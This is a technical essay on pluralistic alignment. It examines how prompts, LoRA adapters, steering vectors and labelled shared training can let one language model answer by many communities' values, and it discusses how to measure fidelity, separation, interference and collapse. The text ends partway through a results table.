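# Can one foundation model hold many different value configurations?

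## What it means for value configurations to stay separate

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. Developers call such a model a foundation model when they build many different products on it. The people who use those products disagree about religion, family, authority and much else, so a single model that could answer by different communities' values would be useful. A value configuration specifies whose values, or which values, a model should answer by. Developers can install one in several ways, but researchers don't yet know how many a single model can hold before they interfere with each other or start to give the same answers.

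### How a model acquires a configuration

Developers train a language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the internet. During post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and then rewarding the answers that are rated highly by people or by a second model that imitates people's ratings. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) explains that when people's answers differ, pretraining rewards a model for producing each answer as often as it occurs in the text, whereas reward-based post-training favours the best-scoring answer every time. For example, a post-trained model asked for a random number almost always gives 7.

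Here, "base model" means the shared model that all variants come from, and a variant is the base model plus one value configuration. The base model has usually been through post-training already, although many papers reserve the term for a network without post-training.

The easiest way to make a variant is with a prompt, which is text that the developer or user places before the question. A persona prompt, for instance, specifies the viewpoint the model should answer from, such as that of a retired Catholic farmer. Prompts leave the model's weights unchanged. In fine-tuning, the developer changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller body of text, such as a community's survey answers or online discussions. If all the weights change, each variant takes up as much storage as the base model.

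Adapters avoid that cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most common kind, low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. The developer freezes it and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. For an input x the layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx,

so the change in the weights is ΔW = BA. B starts at zero, which makes the variant identical to the base model when training begins. The saving is easy to count with the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as typical, a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million entries; the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one 256th of that. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices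 at rank 4 and got a file of 35 megabytes beside a model of 350 gigabytes. A hundred variants would need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Disk space is therefore no serious obstacle to holding many configurations, and the difficulty, if there is one, lies in how the variants behave.

A steering vector changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer outputs, while the model runs, without changing its weights. To make one, researchers record the activations on texts that show a trait and on texts that show its opposite, average each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction v. When the model is in use, they add v to its activations h with some strength α, giving h + αv. This method, called contrastive activation addition, assumes that a trait corresponds to one straight direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026)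 leaves open whether its findings extend to steering methods without that assumption. Across 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering succeeded more often where the two sets of activations formed well-separated clusters.

### A variant as a conditional distribution

All of these methods produce a probability for each answer, given a question and a configuration, or p(answer | question, configuration). They differ in where they put the configuration. In the table, θ stands for the base model's weights, q for the question and c for a community.

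| Where the configuration sits | What the developer keeps for community c | How the variant answers q |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A text | Weights θ, with the text placed before q |
| Shared weights | A label, after one training run on all communities together | New weights θ′, with the label placed before q |
| Separate weights | An adapter or a full copy, Δ_c | Weights θ + Δ_c |
| Activations | A steering vector v_c | Weights θ, with v_c added at one or more layers |

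The list is incomplete, since a method can also intervene when the model picks its output. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), a panel of four personas built from survey data adjusts that choice while the weights stay frozen. Commercial products also combine several places where values are set. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) trace a chatbot's default character to its pretraining data, its fine-tuning, the developer's standing prompt and, in some cases, a written constitution.

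Researchers also have to decide how to measure the distribution of a model's answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) samples 500 answers to each question and counts them. A researcher can also ask the model to write down what percentage of a group would choose each option. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares such written estimates with the answers a model gives in the group's name, and finds that the estimates are the strongest single method. Because two methods can give different distributions for the same model and configuration, a comparison between variants has to use the same method for both.

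A model can also contain information about groups that has little effect on its answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 169 American demographic groups. In some parts of the network, the arrangement of the groups resembled their differences in Pew surveys. But replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher and rests mainly on one small model, but it gives a reason to measure separation in the answers, since information about a community inside the network is of little use to that community if it doesn't affect what its variant says.

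### Three kinds of pluralism

Research on serving people with different values is called pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) introduced the field's usual vocabulary by distinguishing three properties that a model might have.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a query, a set the paper calls the Overton window, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. A steerably pluralistic model takes a query together with an attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a single value, and its response faithfully reflects that attribute. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. Suppose someone asks what to do about a runaway trolley. The Overton model presents the utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical replies together. The steerable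 model argues from duty if the attribute is deontology. The distributional model, over many runs, gives each reply as often as the population would.

Only steerable pluralism requires one model to behave in several ways on demand. A single fixed behaviour can satisfy the Overton definition. For example, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives, without a separate model for each community. A single fixed distribution is also enough to match one population. Asking how many value configurations a model can hold therefore means asking how many attributes it can faithfully steer to.

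The distributional idea still applies, though, because communities disagree internally. Sorensen and colleagues observe that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while a population may still be divided. If 90% of a community would say yes, a variant that always says yes fails to represent the other 10%. Steering toward a community therefore succeeds when the variant's distribution of answers comes close to the community's. They also warn that broadly defined attributes invite stereotyping, and that somebody has to decide which attributes a model may adopt at all; measurement cannot settle that decision.

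### Working definitions

Researchers have not agreed on a measure of any of the four things that matter here, so the following are working definitions, chosen because they are simple to compute. All of them use total variation distance. For two distributions p and r over the same answers,

TV(p, r) = ½ Σ |p(y) − r(y)|,

where the sum runs over the answers y. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no answer. For a yes/no question it is just the difference between the two shares of yes.

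Let h_a be the distribution of answers that members of community a give to a question, and m_a the distribution that the variant for community a gives.

- The error of variant a is E_a, the average of TV(m_a, h_a) over the questions. Its fidelity is 1 − E_a.
- The separation of variants a and b is the average of TV(m_a, m_b) divided by the average of TV(h_a, h_b), or how far the variants differ compared with how far the communities do.
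- Interference is the increase in E_a when the developer adds or activates another configuration c and changes nothing else.
- Collapse is separation near 0 for many pairs of communities that really differ. Any cut-off is arbitrary, so the number itself is more informative than the verdict.

Interference and collapse can occur separately. If a developer keeps a separate adapter for every community and loads one at a time, storing another adapter cannot change the existing ones, so there is no interference. The variants may still collapse, giving nearly the same answers. With steering vectors, overlap is hard to avoid once there are enough of them because, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out, a space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

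Total variation ignores the order of the answers, so a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as a shift to "strongly disagree". Williams and colleagues therefore use it only for unordered options. For rating scales they use Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the answers have moved. A deeper weakness is that E_a treats each question separately, so a variant can look right on every question and still combine opinions in a way that no real population does. Using Phi-3-mini, a small model, and ten demographic groups, Williams and colleagues found that adapters usually matched the groups' answers to single questions better than persona prompts did. But neither method reproduced well how answers to different questions rose and fell together across groups. The correlation with the human pattern was only 0.09 for the adapters and 0.16 for the prompts, compared with 0.999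 between two halves of the human sample.

### An example with two communities

Suppose 90% of community A and 20% of community B would answer yes to a question, and the variants for A and B answer yes 65% and 45% of the time. The communities are 0.70 apart and the variants are 0.20 apart, so the separation is 0.20/0.70 = 0.29. Each variant differs from its own community by 0.25.

Now the developer adds a configuration for community C, and variant A drops to 60%. Its error rises from 0.25 to 0.30, so the interference from C is 0.05. If B stays at 45%, separation also falls, to 0.15/0.70 = 0.21. On a single question this would be weak evidence, because with 500 sampled answers before the change and 500 after, the difference has a standard error of about 0.03. An experiment on interference therefore needs many questions or many more samples.

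The example also shows how fidelity and separation constrain each other. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two variants can differ from the distance between their communities, D, by at most the sum of the variants' errors, E_a + E_b. Separation is therefore at least 1 − (E_a + E_b)/D. Here that minimum is 1 − 0.50/0.70 = 0.29, which equals the observed value because the errors move the two variants directly towards each other. When the errors sum to more than D, the minimum is negative, so fidelity no longer guarantees any separation.

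Real models are often in that position. In the surveys that Sorensen and colleagues used in 2024, American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart in Jensen–Shannon distance, which also obeys the triangle inequality. The post-trained models they tested were between 0.43 and 0.57 from the Japanese answers.

The published measure most similar to the separation ratio comes from Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*. They measure how far each country's answers lie from the average of all countries, in the model's output and in the human data, and divide the first distance by the second. The model flattens the differences between countries if the result is below 100% and exaggerates them if it is above. They simulated 300 respondents per country with four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, using six World Values Survey questions for six countries and a personality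 test for three. A prompt that named only the country produced 184% to 501% of the human differences. A method that assembled detailed fictional respondents produced only 14% to 59%, although it had the lowest error in most comparisons. Part of that flattening may come from the method itself, because it sampled the respondents' personal attributes without regard to country.

Chae and colleagues also artificially shrank the differences in the human data. Giving every country the same average distribution, which is complete collapse, introduced an error only 9.3% as large as the models' typical error on the values questions, and 2.3% as large on the personality test. A table of average errors could hardly reveal such a collapse. Their percentages don't translate directly into the ratio defined above, because they use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which grows roughly with the square of the gap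 when differences are small. The two communities in the example, with a separation of 0.29, would score about 7% on their scale.

Loss of separation between communities is also different from loss of spread within a community. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared the standard deviation of simulated answers with that of human answers within each of twelve countries. The ratio of simulated to human standard deviation fell from 1.22 for the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B to 0.59 after the first stage of post-training. This is a large loss of disagreement within countries, but it doesn't show whether the countries moved closer together. For example, if a model's variant for community A always answers yes and its variant for community B always answers no, neither variant has any spread, but the two are further apart than the communities themselves.

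### Hard cases

The separation ratio becomes unreliable when two communities agree, because its denominator, the distance between the communities, approaches zero. If 50% of one community and 52% of the other say yes, and the variants' figures are 60% and 40%, the ratio is 10. Sampling error makes this worse, since two random samples of 1,000 people from the same evenly divided community differ by nearly two percentage points on average. The remedy is to compute the ratio only for pairs of communities whose distance reaches a threshold. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) treats two groups as different only when the Wasserstein distance between them is at least 0.05. For the remaining pairs, the distance between the variants is a better measure, and it should be small because variants should answer alike when their communities agree.

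Two variants can recommend the same thing in different styles, such as one formal and one chatty. If y were the full text, total variation would be close to 1, since two long replies almost never match word for word. So y has to be the position taken or the action recommended. For free text, somebody, usually another model, must code the replies, which introduces error. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, and found a 48% rate of flips between positive and negative scores. Ranking texts against each other reduced the rate to 29%. A small separation in coded free text may therefore reflect coding error more than a real difference between the variants.

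Caricature produces too much separation. If variant A always says yes and variant B never does, the separation ratio is 1.00/0.70 = 1.43. The errors are 0.10 and 0.20, lower than in the original example, so a ranking by fidelity would prefer the caricature to the flattened pair. In the experiments of Chae and colleagues, such a ranking mostly favoured the flattened pair. *CoMPosT* (2023) defines caricature as exaggeration of the features that make a group recognisable, and notes that being recognisable is not itself a fault, because groups do differ greatly on some topics. Kim and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of steering, which requires a model to express each value at a specified strength, so overshooting counts as failure. Separation also means little without fidelity when the variants are swapped. If variant A says yes 20% of the time and variant B 90%, separation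 is a perfect 1.00, but both errors are 0.70. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could miss such an inversion too.

The most troublesome case is a variant that matches its community on surveys but not when a user asks for advice. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading models a standard values questionnaire, then had them choose actions in 3,000 situations from Reddit posts, where each option expressed a different value. The values in their questionnaire answers and in their chosen actions correlated at only 0.32. The study tested the models' default characters, not variants for communities, so it does not show how far a configuration would carry over from surveys to advice, but it does give a reason to test this. Explicit instructions worked better. When told to pick the action that best fitted a given value, four of the models were right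 88.7% of the time on average, and somewhat less often when told to act as a person who holds that value.

Error and separation therefore need to be measured separately for surveys and for advice. Matching outputs in one setting is weak evidence of a match in another, since different priorities can lead to the same choices. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a domain in which models reached similar accuracy even though their decision processes matched the target organisation's to very different degrees. People's own answers also vary between settings. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the correlation between 47 people's questionnaire answers and their choices was just 0.41. In the Sri Lankan pilot behind *LKValues* (2026), many respondents called "political freedom" not very important when the question used the term, but endorsed it more strongly when a concrete scenario raised it. A fair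 target for advice has to come from members of the community who faced the same scenarios as the model.

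## How much capacity a value configuration needs

A variant needs information about a community to answer as that community would, and that information must be in either the base model or the configuration. A limit on how much a configuration can hold would therefore also limit how many communities one model could serve. One can argue that storage won't be the limiting factor, because a model that already knows a culture needs only a few more bits to answer by its values, and an adapter holds tens of millions of bits. Adapter capacity has been measured better than the number of extra bits a model needs.

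### How many bits an adapter holds

The first capacity estimates were for whole models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. The birth dates, employers and other facts were random, so a model could reproduce them only by storing them. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter (trainable weight) when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of networks trained on random labels.

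Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-string method to adapters. Each of their training texts consists of 64 tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes, drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A token then carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a text 704. A model that assigns a text x the probability p(x) can compress it to −log₂ p(x) bits, so the number of bits it has memorised is

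m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x)).

One random text gives no information about another, so any saving below 704 bits must come from memorisation. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random texts not used in training and found less than a quarter of a bit memorised per text. They then trained each adapter on larger and larger sets of texts and took the highest total number of bits memorised as its capacity.

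| Base model | What they trained | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 2.2 million parameters | All weights | 3.95 |
| Same | Adapter of rank 16 | 3.40 |
| Same | Adapter of rank 1 | 2.39 |
| Same | Adapter of rank 8, attention layers only | 2.03 |
| Same | 190 trained vectors placed before the input | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Adapter of rank 1 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Adapter of rank 1 | 2.00 |

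An adapter's capacity depends on where it is placed and on the base model, as well as on its number of parameters. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. In the small model, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as one of the same size on the attention layers. In the smaller Qwen2.5 model, it stored more than four times as much. Readings for three models from the older Pythia family were lower, between 0.73 and 1.32 bits. Most readings were still rising when training stopped, so Tan and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

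Studies with other kinds of data also find that an adapter's capacity is finite and grows with rank. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), adapters of a fixed rank saturated as they were given more to learn, and adapters of a higher rank could learn more before saturating. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) fits a power law to adapters on Qwen3-8B, in which memorisation increases with rank and gets harder as the text gets longer.

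### The storage calculation

Tan and colleagues extrapolate their rates to a model of practical size, with 7 billion parameters, though they measured no adapter on a model above 1.5 billion. A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of the larger model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it would hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

A community's answers to a survey of 250 questions with four options each can be stored as the share of people who chose each option. The four shares for a question add up to 100%, so three of them determine the fourth. Eight bits per share give steps of 0.4 percentage points, which is finer than the sampling error of a survey of 1,000 people. The full table then needs 250 × 3 × 8 = 6,000 bits.

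Such a table omits the correlations between answers to different questions, which Williams and colleagues found that both adapters and persona prompts reproduce badly. The raw data include these correlations. If 1,000 people each answer 250 four-option questions, at 2 bits per answer, the complete survey takes 500,000 bits.

| What the adapter has to store | Bits | How many fit in 80 million bits |
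|---|---|---|
| Answer shares for 250 questions | 6,000 | 13,333 |
| Answer shares for 3,000 four-option advice scenarios | 72,000 | 1,111 |
| Every answer of 1,000 people to 250 questions | 500,000 | 160 |

The result holds under much less favourable assumptions. A rank-1 adapter on the same model would have about 2.5 million parameters, and at the lowest Pythia rate it would hold 1.8 million bits, enough for 300 tables or three complete surveys. If the developer gives every community its own adapter, one table uses less than 0.01% of a rank-16 adapter. Storage could become tight only if many thousands of communities shared one adapter, or if a configuration needed far more information than a survey contains.

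### What different kinds of training store

How much an adapter can hold is also different from how much ordinary training puts into it. Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on answers that the developer supplies, with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that the model generates itself. They used the same 2.2-million-parameter adapter for both. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, a common version that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards.

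On three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both ended at about 94% to 96% accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO about 57. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter had room for more than 4 million bits.

They also planted random codes in a second task, as answers that the model could learn only from training. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit codes, whereas GRPO stored none. GRPO can reward only answers that the model happens to produce. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, at most 10 of the 1,536 sampled answers were right.

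These were codes rather than values, but the same mechanism could matter for communities whose views the base model seldom expresses. On a question with four options, the model will probably pick each one occasionally, so training can reward the option the community prefers. In free-form advice, the model may never produce reasoning that a small religious community would recognise as its own. If so, the developer would have to supply examples, however much capacity the adapter has.

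### How little a model needs if it knows the culture

The claim that a configuration takes few bits has support from other tasks. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how long a computer program must be to bring a given model to a given score. For a task T, a score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

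C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program can contain an adapter, a prompt or a compressed set of training examples. Its length includes whatever it contains, but not the model itself. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the length of any program we build is an upper bound on the minimum.

Some of the bounds are very low. Before post-training, the tested models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, smaller than the survey table above, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

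The last part of the improvement required a far larger program. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits for its best score in mathematics and 25 million for its best in following instructions. Either program would fit in a rank-16 adapter. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, improved in mathematics until the program reached 50 billion bits, over 600 times what such an adapter holds. After post-training, increasing the program size beyond 10,000 bits made little difference, but the post-training data had included both tasks.

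Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested no task about values or culture, so their results could suggest that a value configuration needs either little capacity or a lot. A configuration for a widely documented culture may resemble the cases in which a few thousand bits bring out what the model already contains. But post-training rarely includes practice in answering as a small community, so models without post-training may be the better comparison for such a community. In that case, a rough likeness would need few bits, but a high-fidelity one would need many.

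Prompt length gives another upper bound on the capacity a value configuration needs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes at most 17 bits, so a persona prompt of 100 tokens takes at most 1,700 bits. If that prompt were enough to produce a faithful variant, the configuration would need no more than that. However, a short prompt may not produce a faithful variant. Eight bits are enough to name any country, but the country-name prompts that Chae and colleagues tested exaggerated the differences between countries.

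If the base model does not know the culture, the configuration has to supply that knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that pretraining stores rare material poorly. When seven eighths of the training text was filler and each useful fact was presented 100 times, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a label, similar to a website's name, at the start of each useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. These facts were invented, but facts about a community with few texts online are in a similar position.

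### Describing preferences with a few numbers

Another way to estimate the size of a configuration is to count the numbers needed to describe a person's preferences. Most of this research concerns reward models, which score answers during post-training. Developers train them on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. An ordinary reward model scores an answer the same way for every user. Personalised versions represent each user with a short list of numbers.

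Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a weighted sum. A network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a vector e(x, y) of 4,096 numbers. A shared matrix V converts this vector into K scores, and user u has K weights w_u, which say how much each score counts:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

The probability that a user prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two answers' rewards. With K = 10 weights per user and 8 bits per weight, each user's configuration takes 80 bits. The matrix has 40,960 entries, but all users share one copy.

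Other methods represent a user differently. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) gives each person an ideal point, so that the person prefers whichever answer lies closer to it. Each point is a mixture of K shared prototypes. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a vector for each user from a few choices, and applies this to three simulated robotics settings and two language tasks. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the reward model relies less on the user's vector when the evidence about that user is uncertain. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives users adapters that share the matrix B and differ only in the matrix multiplied by it, which confines everyone's weight changes to the same few directions.

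It is hard to say how many dimensions are enough. Bose and colleagues chose K between 2 and 50 by testing on held-out data, but did not report the values they chose. In the same comparison, the variational method and PAL used 512 dimensions. One dataset in the comparison consists of simulated users, each a mixture of ten existing reward models, so ten dimensions suffice by construction. The PRISM dataset is more informative. In it, 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated answers to prompts that often touch on values. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a reward model shared by all users.

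That result has not held up. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a fault in the published code. It formatted the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected one as a programming list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart without learning anything about preferences. After they fixed this, accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. According to their correspondence with the LoRe team, the same fault had affected the published accuracies.

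Eldagla and colleagues then built their own version, which splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part, w_u = w̄ + δ_u. They tested it with between 1 and 20 dimensions on 200 users of Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three percentage points more than the original reward model. Deleting every personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For 60 new users, learning a personal part from 5 choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and learning it from 50 choices brought no gain. The personal parts gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

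The method can find personal differences when they are strong enough. For simulated users with conflicting tastes, a user's own direction predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a shared direction. Accuracy stopped improving at about four dimensions. The method also recovered two opposed groups planted in the PRISM data.

These experiments recovered hardly any differences between real people's preferences, so they do not show that a few dimensions can capture those differences. Eldagla and colleagues say they may have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded in another way. They used a single reward model of 8 billion parameters, and the typical PRISM user had only about 15 held-back choices. The datasets may be part of the reason, since Chen and colleagues argue that rigid rating instructions suppress disagreement. Developers also have more evidence about a community than about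 one person, because they can pool all its members' choices. The evidence that a value configuration needs little capacity therefore comes more from the experiments with short programs than from low-dimensional models of preference.

### Why millions of labels are not millions of behaviours

A few dimensions are enough to describe a very large number of value configurations. Ten dimensions with five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, and 24 bits are enough to tell them apart. This doesn't show that a model can hold that many value configurations.

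A label only selects a behaviour, and the model may respond to many labels in the same way. Suppose that moving through all five levels of one dimension raises the share of yes answers to a question from 40% to 60% in even steps of 5 points. With 500 sampled answers per variant, 5 points is less than twice the standard error of the difference, so neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart on that question. A researcher could distinguish them over many questions if the model does respond in even steps. Sampling 500 answers to 250 questions for every label would take 1.2 trillion answers.

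Even if all the behaviours are distinct, they may not be faithful. Ten dimensions cannot represent a community that differs from the others in an eleventh way, even with finer levels on each dimension. LoRe also uses the same weights for a user on every prompt, so it can fit a user who values bluntness in medical advice and tact in family matters only if the shared scores happen to make that distinction. Most of the ten million combinations describe no group that anyone has surveyed, so there is no data to measure their fidelity against.

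Eldagla and colleagues simulated users who each had a different combination of preferences on ten axes. They knew the correct answer for each user, but their method still matched roughly half of the users to somebody else's direction, which illustrates how much information is lost between label and behaviour. A related difficulty with steering vectors is that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a model is not the number of values it can express independently.

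### Memorised answers and new questions

The storage calculation shows that a community's survey answers fit in an adapter, but not that the variant will answer other questions as the community would. An adapter could store all 250 answer distributions exactly, with perfect fidelity and separation on the survey, and still leave the model's default views unchanged on a 251st question.

Random strings cannot settle this, because they contain nothing to generalise. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a network with random weights, which had learned no language. After they made the overall scale of its output trainable, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 it stored on the pretrained network. Capacity in this sense therefore doesn't depend on whether the base model knows anything about a culture.

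Spare capacity can even make predictions worse. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training choices but predicted only 61% of new ones, fewer than the original reward model. It nearly matched that model with a single shared direction and got worse as Eldagla and colleagues added more. Their own version, which penalised large weights, fitted only 72.5% of the training choices but predicted 67% of new ones.

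Morris and colleagues similarly observed that models trained from scratch on ordinary text memorised individual texts until their capacity was full, and only then began to rely on general patterns instead. A table of 6,000 bits would fill less than 0.01% of an adapter that can hold 80 million. An adapter on a pretrained model may behave differently because the model has already learned general patterns, but the adapter is large enough to memorise the table without using them.

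The experiments with short programs suggest a way to test the objection. The 4,358 bits that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% improved its answers to problems not in the program, so most of the gain must have come from abilities the model already had. A developer could limit a value configuration to a few thousand bits in the same way, train it on a community's answers about some topics, and measure its fidelity on others. If fidelity rose on the new topics, memorised answers could not explain the improvement.

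## Training many configurations into one set of weights

A developer can train a single set of weights on data from all the communities instead of keeping one adapter per community. The storage figures suggest that the weights have enough capacity for this. But the same weights must produce different answers to the same question, and training on one community's data can undo what the model learned from another's. The amount of damage depends most on whether each training example is labeled with its community.

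### How one community's training can undo another's

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. At each step, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose communities A and B each supply half of the data and have gradients g_a and g_b. The shared step moves the weights by −η(g_a + g_b)/2, which changes A's loss by approximately

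−(η/2)(‖g_a‖² + g_a·g_b).

The first term in the brackets is the progress that comes from A's own data, and the second, an inner product, is the effect of B's data on A. The second term is positive if the two communities' gradients point in broadly the same direction. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and the model improves more slowly for A than it would if B's data had no effect on A. If it is also larger in magnitude than ‖g_a‖², the step makes the model worse for A.

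In the earlier example, 90% of community A and 20% of community B say yes. Suppose a model has a single weight z and says yes with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With the usual loss, a community's gradient equals p minus the share of its members who say yes. At p = 0.50, the gradients are −0.40 for A and +0.30 for B, and their product is −0.12. With η = 1, the shared step lowers A's loss by about 0.020 and raises B's by about 0.015. Training converges to p = 0.55, where the gradients are −0.35 and +0.35 and cancel.

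Both communities now get a model that says yes 55% of the time. Each variant has an error of 0.35, and their separation is zero. If A had supplied 90% of the data, the model would have said yes 83% of the time, with an error of 0.07 for A and 0.63 for B. A larger model would do no better, because a model of any size gives the same output probabilities for the same input.

### What a label changes

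We can add a label c to the input, +1 for A and −1 for B, and give the model a second weight w, so that z = u + wc. The gradient for A is (p_A − 0.9) times the vector (1, 1), and the gradient for B is (p_B − 0.2) times (1, −1). The inner product of these gradients is zero, so neither community's data affect the other's loss. Training ends at u = 0.41 and w = 1.79, where the model gives yes a probability of 90% for A and 20% for B.

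The gradients can conflict even with a label. If the label is 1 for A and 0 for B, the inner product at the start is again −0.12, and the first step moves B's answers in the wrong direction. Training still ends with both communities at their correct figures, because some setting of the two weights makes both gradients zero. So a negative inner product during training doesn't show that the variants will collapse. Collapse is unavoidable only when no setting of the weights suits both communities, as in the case without a label.

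This result guarantees less for a real network than for a model with two weights, because the label has to affect the answer through many layers and training may never find weights that make it do so. Robbani found a similar problem in Mistral-7B, which represented demographic groups internally but hardly used them. But even unlabelled text often shows which community it came from through its language, dialect or examples, and these can serve as a partial label.

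### The argument that shared weights must collapse

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, argue that conflict between cultures is too severe for ordinary shared weights, which they call dense. Their argument begins with a property named cultural sparsity. They describe each group k by the average μ_k and the spread Σ_k of its answers in the model's internal space, which has m dimensions. Two groups i and j are culturally sparse if

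(μ_i − μ_j)ᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ (μ_i − μ_j) ≫ m,

where Σ̄ is the average of the two spreads. The left side is the squared distance between the groups' centres, measured in units of the variation within the groups.

Sun and colleagues then prove what they call the mean-collapse theorem, which represents the dense model as a single bell curve (a Gaussian) fitted to the pooled answers of all groups. The best fit is centred on the weighted average of the group centres, where there may be hardly any real answers. For two equally large groups whose centres are δ standard deviations apart, the density of answers at the midpoint is about 2e^(−δ²/8) times the density at either centre, or about 2% when δ = 6. The fitted curve must also be wide enough to cover both groups, which the researchers take to mean vague, noncommittal replies.

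Their remedy, CuMA (Cultural Mixture of Adapters), keeps the base model frozen and adds eight adapters that all communities share. The system turns a user's profile into a sentence, such as one describing a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand, and a small frozen model converts the sentence into a vector e_d. For each token, a trained router combines this vector with the token's activations h and gives every adapter a score. The two adapters with the highest scores are active, and the layer computes

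h′ = W₀h + Σ g_i B_i A_i h,

where the weight g_i is zero for the other six. An additional loss term discourages the router from sending everything to the same few adapters. Communities with different values can therefore change different weights during training, and similar communities can share them.

Sun and colleagues tested CuMA with two 8-billion-parameter base models on three datasets. On WorldValuesBench, built from the World Values Survey, a model predicts how a person with a given profile answered a question. The team used 500,000 of its examples, covering 65 countries. On the preference datasets Community Alignment and PRISM, the models also wrote replies. The table gives the WorldValuesBench results, where distance means the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the human ones.

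| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy (distance) | Qwen3-8B: accuracy (distance) | Qwen3-8B: accuracy on new profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.42% (0.397) | 31.68% (0.385) | not reported |
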